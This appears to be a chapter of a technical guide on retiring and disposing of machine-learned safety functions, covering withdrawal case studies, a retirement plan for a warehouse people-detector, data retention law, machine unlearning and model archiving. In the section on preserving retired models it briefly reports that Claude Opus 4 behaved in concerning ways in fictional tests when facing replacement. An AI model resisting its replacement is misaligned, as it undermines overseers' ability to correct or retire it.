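The provider can resolve the apparent conflict between "immediately" and IEC's requirement for an impact analysis before removal by analysing each possible measure before anything goes wrong. The words "as appropriate" let it choose among those measures. A hospital that disables a faulty alarm within the hour may leave patients with no alarm at all. A prepared analysis might show that disabling the alarm is safe only if a nurse checks each patient every 15 minutes, and the provider could then act quickly without guessing. Like Article 25, Article 20 does not apply yet and will not apply directly to the warehouse vehicle.

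### Four withdrawals

IEC 61508 did not govern any of the following withdrawals, but its steps are a useful way to compare them.

The University of Michigan hospital's sepsis alert is the closest to a learned safety function. A committee responsible for clinical AI decided to switch it off, which the hospital did in April 2020, according to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee. This decision corresponds to IEC's authorisation step, and the committee had a clear reason, since the alerts had become unreliable. Their short letter does not describe an impact analysis or explain how staff watched for sepsis afterwards. They call the event a decommissioning, though "suspension" would fit better if the hospital intended to bring the alert back.

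Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, went through several of the events in the table above. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition. Ending the service took the cars off the road along with their software, so no pedestrian lost a protection. General Motors published no hazard analysis with the announcement, but withdrawing a whole service needs one much less than removing a detector from a vehicle that keeps driving.

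Second Sight's withdrawal did far more harm to the people who relied on its product. The company made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people limited vision by sending camera signals to electrodes on the retina. Strickland and Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) that the company phased out its retinal implants in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. More than 350 people had received the implants, and they could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. Surgery to remove an implant has its own risks. The company chose to end the product, but the reported events show little sign that it had a workable plan for existing users.

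On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that its AI Pin, a wearable assistant that relied on learned models running on remote servers, would stop connecting to them on 28 February. Owners lost calls, messages and the assistant's answers. Humane gave them ten days' notice and told them to save their data first, which covers part of a decommissioning plan. Ten days may be enough to replace a gadget like this, which had no safety function, but operators would rarely be able to replace and validate a safety function in that time.

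### Removing the camera model from design A

In design A, only the camera model makes the vehicle brake for people. Suppose the manufacturer discontinues the camera, and the supplier decides to fit laser scanners to all 200 vehicles and retire the model. A plan could run as follows.

1. Analyse the impact. Engineers visit each building and list everything that relies on the detector, including people in the aisles, the robot arm and any models trained on its labels. They also record a new effect: the scanner stops for pallets as well as people, so converted vehicles will stop more often and the vehicles behind them must keep their distance.
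2. Authorise the removal. The safety manager approves the request after an independent person has reviewed the analysis.
3. Return to stage 5. The braking function moves from one system to another, so the designers allocate it to the scanner with the required SIL and repeat the later stages.
4. Convert each vehicle. Technicians take it out of traffic, fit the scanner and validate it in a closed aisle with the detector switched off. The vehicle goes back among people only after the scanner has passed.
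5. Manage the mixed fleet. At 20 vehicles a week, the conversion takes ten weeks. A coloured light shows which vehicles have scanners, and staff learn how the two kinds behave.
6. Account for every copy. The supplier checks all 200 serial numbers. A vehicle in storage gets a physical lock until a technician has converted it.
7. Close the record. The log contains the impact analysis, the plan, the scanner's test results and the date on which each vehicle lost its detector.

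With this order of work, no vehicle runs among people without working protection. The supplier also needs interim protection in case it discovers a dangerous fault and has to switch the detector off at once. Parking all the vehicles eliminates the hazard they pose, but the warehouse would probably bring in forklift trucks with human drivers, which can also hit people. The impact analysis has to compare those risks.

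One alternative is to limit the vehicles to 0.3 metres per second and fit a soft bumper that applies the brake on contact. With the usual delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3² / (2 × 1) = 0.135 metres

to stop after contact. With a heavier load that reduces the deceleration to 0.75, the distance is 0.15 metres. A bumper that can compress by 20 centimetres could absorb that movement, provided that tests show the force on a person to be harmless. The vehicles would take five times as long over each journey, so managers might put up with the arrangement for a few days but not for ten weeks. The supplier would need to design and validate the bumper in advance, since an emergency leaves no time for either.

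### Deciding in advance when to retire a model

Mechanical equipment eventually wears out, which forces a decision about its future, but retraining can keep postponing that decision for a model. Each month, another release costs less than a new protection, so the detector may stay in use for many years without anyone deciding that it should. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends planning for retirement at the start of a project, when the supplier has no existing fleet to defend.

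For design A, the supplier might agree these criteria with its assessor before the first vehicle enters service.

| Subject | What starts the retirement process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spare cameras | Only 45 are left and no more are on sale | The replacement must be ready before they run out |
| Releases | No new version has passed its tests for six months | The supplier can no longer correct drift |
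| Alternatives | A conventional device can do the same job at the required SIL | It would not need new evidence every month |
| Expertise | The supplier loses the staff or test site needed to assess new versions | Nobody could properly approve later releases |
| Age | Five years have passed since the first approval, and a full reassessment does not support further use | Retraining sets no end date of its own |

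The figure for cameras is based on how long a replacement takes. If 2% of the fleet's cameras fail each month, the supplier uses four a month. Designing, validating and assessing the scanner might take six months, and fitting it another ten weeks, a little over eight months in total. The supplier would need about 33 cameras in that time, so starting when 45 are left allows a margin for bad luck. A supplier that waited until ten were left would run out in less than three months, with most of the fleet still unconverted.

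These criteria start the retirement process but do not switch the detector off. A dangerous fault needs immediate suspension, with the slow vehicles and soft bumpers as interim protection. The list leaves out injuries and near misses because the detector in design A exists to prevent them, so a criterion based on them would trigger retirement too late.

The age limit is the most debatable item. A detector with a good record might be safer after five years than an unfamiliar replacement, and an automatic end date could therefore reduce safety. So the date in the table leads to a reassessment, and the model is retired only if the evidence for continued use is too weak. The supplier has to make the case for keeping the model, and customers do not have to prove that it has become dangerous. An assessor should be wary if the supplier asks to move the date shortly before it arrives, especially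 if the only new argument is the cost of the scanners.

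## Disposal: what happens to weights, training data and records

Once laser scanners have replaced the camera model on every vehicle, nobody depends on the model any longer, but the supplier still has it. Disposal means deciding what to do with the weights, data, hardware and records that remain. A model is harder to dispose of than a vehicle, which is harmless once crushed, because a model is a file and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. An engineer can restore a retired version from a backup in minutes, another team can build it into a new product, and a thief can copy it without removing the original.

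### What a retrained system leaves behind

| Item | Who may need it later | Harm that keeping it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of every version | Accident investigators, and engineers who compare versions | Theft, reuse without monitoring, and possible leaks of personal data |
| Training images | Engineers looking for the cause of an error | They show workers' faces and habits |
| Test recordings | Assessors checking an old result | The same privacy risk, and they lose their value as a test if someone trains on them |
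| Operating logs and footage | Investigators, insurers and injured people | They show who was where, and when |
| Models trained on the detector's labels | Customers who still use them | They repeat the detector's errors after it has gone |
| Safety cases and change records | Regulators, courts and the designers of a replacement | They describe weaknesses that an attacker could use |

Copies also end up in places nobody lists. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends searching backups and non-production systems, such as a server where an engineer once tested a new version.

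### Keeping records and erasing personal data

If a vehicle hits someone in October, investigators need the October version of the detector. The September or November version might recognise the person in the same images, but that would not explain the accident.

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep five classes of document available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the quality management documents, records of changes that an independent body approved, that body's decisions, and the EU declaration of conformity. The list does not include weights, training data or logs, so a provider could delete the model and still comply with Article 18 by keeping the documents.

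Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one is not yet in force and will not bind the warehouse supplier directly. It also fits long-lived machines badly, because the ten years may run out while a system with a 15-year life is still in use. The article does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether each new version starts a new period. If a provider goes bankrupt, each member state decides how the documents remain available.

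The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, bars an organisation from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and lets people ask for erasure in certain circumstances. Footage of recognisable warehouse staff is personal data. An organisation can refuse erasure if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims, so the supplier can probably justify keeping footage of an accident. Article 18 of the AI Act gives it little reason to keep 15 years of ordinary footage, because the article covers documents and not images.

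### When a model contains personal data

Deleting the images may not be enough, because a network can memorise some of its training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it meets two conditions for every person in the training data:

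- The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use. Some models fail the assessment because of what they are designed to do, such as imitate a particular person's voice.

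The people detector returns only a position and a confidence score, so ordinary queries are unlikely to reveal much about anyone. But an archive contains the weights, and the supplier would have to test whether someone could extract images or other personal details from them. One assessment may not remain valid, because the EDPB expects authorities to take account of technological developments. A version that was anonymous when stored might not be ten years later, if extraction methods improve. *Continuous validation* advises owners to protect an archived model like raw personal data unless they have vetted it thoroughly.

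If the supplier collected the footage unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, the authority can order erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate, and it may consider whether retraining would be enough instead. The EDPB considers that if the supplier can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it and the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. A supplier that may have collected its data unlawfully therefore has a strong incentive to claim anonymity, and an authority should examine that claim closely.

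### Removing one person's data

Suppose the detector was trained on images of a worker who has the right to have them erased. Deleting the image files is straightforward. The supplier has three main options for removing the images' influence on the model, a task researchers call machine unlearning.

Full retraining starts again from random weights and uses only the remaining data. It is the simplest form of exact unlearning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) defines unlearning as exact when the models it can produce have the same distribution as models trained on the remaining data alone. A supplier who already retrains from scratch every month can do this with little extra work. If the next version begins from the current weights, or learns from labels that the current detector produced, some influence of the erased images may remain.

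Partitioned training reduces the cost. In a method called SISA, the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. An erasure request then requires retraining only for the model that used the erased data, and the guarantee is still exact. If the supplier made ten partitions, one request would need about a tenth of the usual training. The saving disappears when requests are frequent. Thirty requests spread at random would affect

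10 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) ≈ 9.6

partitions on average, or almost all of them. Each component also learns from only a tenth of the images, which may make it worse at recognising unusual postures. Even if only one component changes, the combined detector is a new version and needs validation.

Approximate unlearning trains the existing weights a little further, which is intended to make the model behave as if it had never seen the erased data. This method requires the least computation but does not formally guarantee that result, so the supplier has to rely on tests.

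None of these options works for archived versions. If the worker's images entered the training set with version 60 and stayed there, they influenced 121 of the 180 versions. The supplier could retrain all 121 without the images, but the results would be different models from the ones that ran on the vehicles, and an investigator could not use them to establish what the originals did. The supplier can therefore either keep the originals under strict control or destroy them.

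### Whether unlearned data can come back

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five approximate unlearning methods. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained language models until the models could repeat every detail. They then used each method to unlearn some of the details and tried to recover them with full access to the unlearned model.

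After one erasure method was applied, the auditors recovered about 97% of the postcode information, even though the model gave no correct postcodes when asked directly. That figure comes from only five people's postcodes, and the scoring gives credit for each correct character. But random guessing would get only about 7% of the characters right, so the small sample does not explain the result. Another method resisted recovery better, though a wider search still found traces. A comparison model trained without the erased details had nothing to recover.

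Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, also found that how much a model appeared to have forgotten varied substantially with the language of the question. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that information about the erased data was still readable from the models' internal activity after unlearning appeared to have succeeded. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that high scores on standard tests of forgetting can create a false sense of security, because those tests use only straightforward questions.

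*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), by contrast, presents a method that it calls almost irreversible. In its test, a model retrained on two of five erased topics answered only 3 of 60 questions about the other three after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Hu and colleagues' audit used a different test, so this result does not show that the method would have passed it. All these studies used language models, and they do not show how easily anyone could recover a worker's image from a people detector. They are still a good reason not to accept a claim of erasure just because the model no longer gives the right answer.

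Even exact unlearning can leave erased text exposed if the original model is kept. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has both the original model and one retrained without the erased text, and who knows the first half of each erased passage. In one experiment, the attacker recovered the rest of the passage exactly in 0.4% of cases using the retrained model alone, 10.1% using the original alone, and 22.4% by comparing the two, because the differences between them helped reveal what had been erased.

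A supplier that archives every version creates many such pairs. Successive versions of the detector also differ because of new images, so comparing them may reveal less than it did in the experiment. Still, the supplier cannot truthfully tell the worker that his data is gone from its systems while an old version trained on it remains in an open folder.

### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It is meant to stop companies from continuing to benefit from data they should not have had. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 action against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021, the FTC gave the photo-storage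 company Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data.

That wording can cover many versions of a retrained system. If the supplier used unlawful footage in version 60 and each later version started from the weights of the one before, all the later versions were developed partly from that footage, even if the supplier deleted the images at once. If each later version started afresh from lawful data, none of them was developed from the footage. A customer's fire-door model that learned from version 60's labels might also be covered. Where the model is the only protection, as in design A, the supplier would also have to remove it safely from service within the 90 days, so it needs a record of which data went into each version before any order arrives.

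The remedy remains available but has fallen out of favour. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". He also said that all options were still available.

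On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its sister company Match. OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The settlement prohibits both dating companies from misrepresenting how they collect and share data. It imposed no financial penalty, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai nevertheless deleted the photos and the models trained on them, Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models.

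The case shows that scrutiny can lead a company to delete models without an order against that company, though Clarifai's deletion came 12 years after it received the photos. The public evidence for the deletion is Clarifai's own statement, and outsiders can't easily check that every copy is gone.

### An archive of 180 versions

Twelve versions a year over a 15-year service life make 180 versions of the people detector. To reproduce a past braking decision, the supplier needs more than the weights:

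- the weights, with a hash to show that the file has not changed
- the software that prepared the image, ran the network and commanded the brake, with its settings, including the confidence threshold
- the camera's calibration, and a working computer of the right type or a tested substitute, because different processors can round numbers differently
- a log of which version each vehicle was running, and when
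- the images that the camera recorded just before the event

The test results and the safety case for that version should be in the same place, so that investigators can compare the decision with what the supplier claimed. The storage needed depends mostly on how much footage the supplier keeps. The file sizes here are illustrative.

| Material | Assumption | Total over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 megabytes per version | 18 gigabytes |
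| Software and settings | 5 gigabytes per version | 900 gigabytes |
| Test recordings | 1,000 at first and 200 new ones a month, at 20 megabytes each | about 740 gigabytes |
| Training images | 50,000 new ones a month, at half a megabyte each | 4.5 terabytes |
| Footage of every encounter with a person | 200 vehicles with 10,000 encounters a year, at 20 megabytes each | 600 terabytes |

All 180 sets of weights would fit on a memory stick. The footage of encounters takes up more than 30,000 times as much space and reveals the most about the staff. Keeping less of it would therefore save money and protect privacy. Each vehicle could overwrite its recordings after seven days unless it brakes sharply or hits something, or someone reports a near miss.

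The supplier can also delete most training images earlier than the weights. Replaying a decision requires the model and the camera's input, but not the training images. Those images help to explain why the model made an error, for instance because few of them showed people kneeling. A table of how many images showed each posture, building and light level would provide much of that explanation without identifying anyone. But once the images were deleted, nobody could discover a pattern that the table left out, such as a shortage of people in wheelchairs.

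The archive needs testing, as a model in escrow does. Once a year, the supplier could restore a few old versions, replay some test recordings through them and check that the results match the original outputs.

### Preserving or destroying retired models

Old models are worth keeping for more than accident investigation. The supplier compares every later release with the first approved version, so it needs that version for as long as the detector is in service. Researchers can also use old models to study how behaviour changes between versions.

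Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This is more than most product makers would need to do. One reason is research, and another is that some users prefer particular models. A third is that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 behaved in ways Anthropic found concerning when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It interviews each model before retirement and keeps the record with the weights, though it does not promise to act on the answers.

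Preserving a model is much cheaper than keeping it in use. Anthropic describes storing weights as low-cost, whereas the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to doing the same for every later model.

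The argument for destroying old versions is that stored copies can lead to harm. A thief could study an old detector for weaknesses that the current one shares. An engineer in a hurry could load a retired version onto a spare vehicle. Personal data may remain in the weights and could leak for as long as the file exists. Theft of a general-purpose model that its developer withdrew as dangerous could do far more harm than theft of a people detector. But a supplier also has a bad reason to destroy old versions, because the version that missed a person may be the best evidence against the supplier.

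For a safety function, a sealed archive with an end date is better than permanent preservation or immediate destruction. The supplier could keep each version for ten years after its replacement, which would mean holding about 120 retired versions at a time. It could keep the first approved version until ten years after the detector leaves service. An independent custodian should hold a second copy so that the archive still exists if someone is injured by a vehicle whose maker has closed.

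Encryption makes the end date easier to enforce. If the supplier encrypts each archived version with its own key, destroying that key makes all encrypted copies of that version unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. *Continuous validation* calls this cryptographic erasure, and recommends recording what the owner deleted, when, and on whose authority. Cryptographic erasure does not affect unencrypted copies on vehicles, which technicians must still find and wipe. Before destroying a key, the supplier should check for open investigations, legal claims and unanswered erasure requests. The person who approves the destruction should not belong to the team that built the model.
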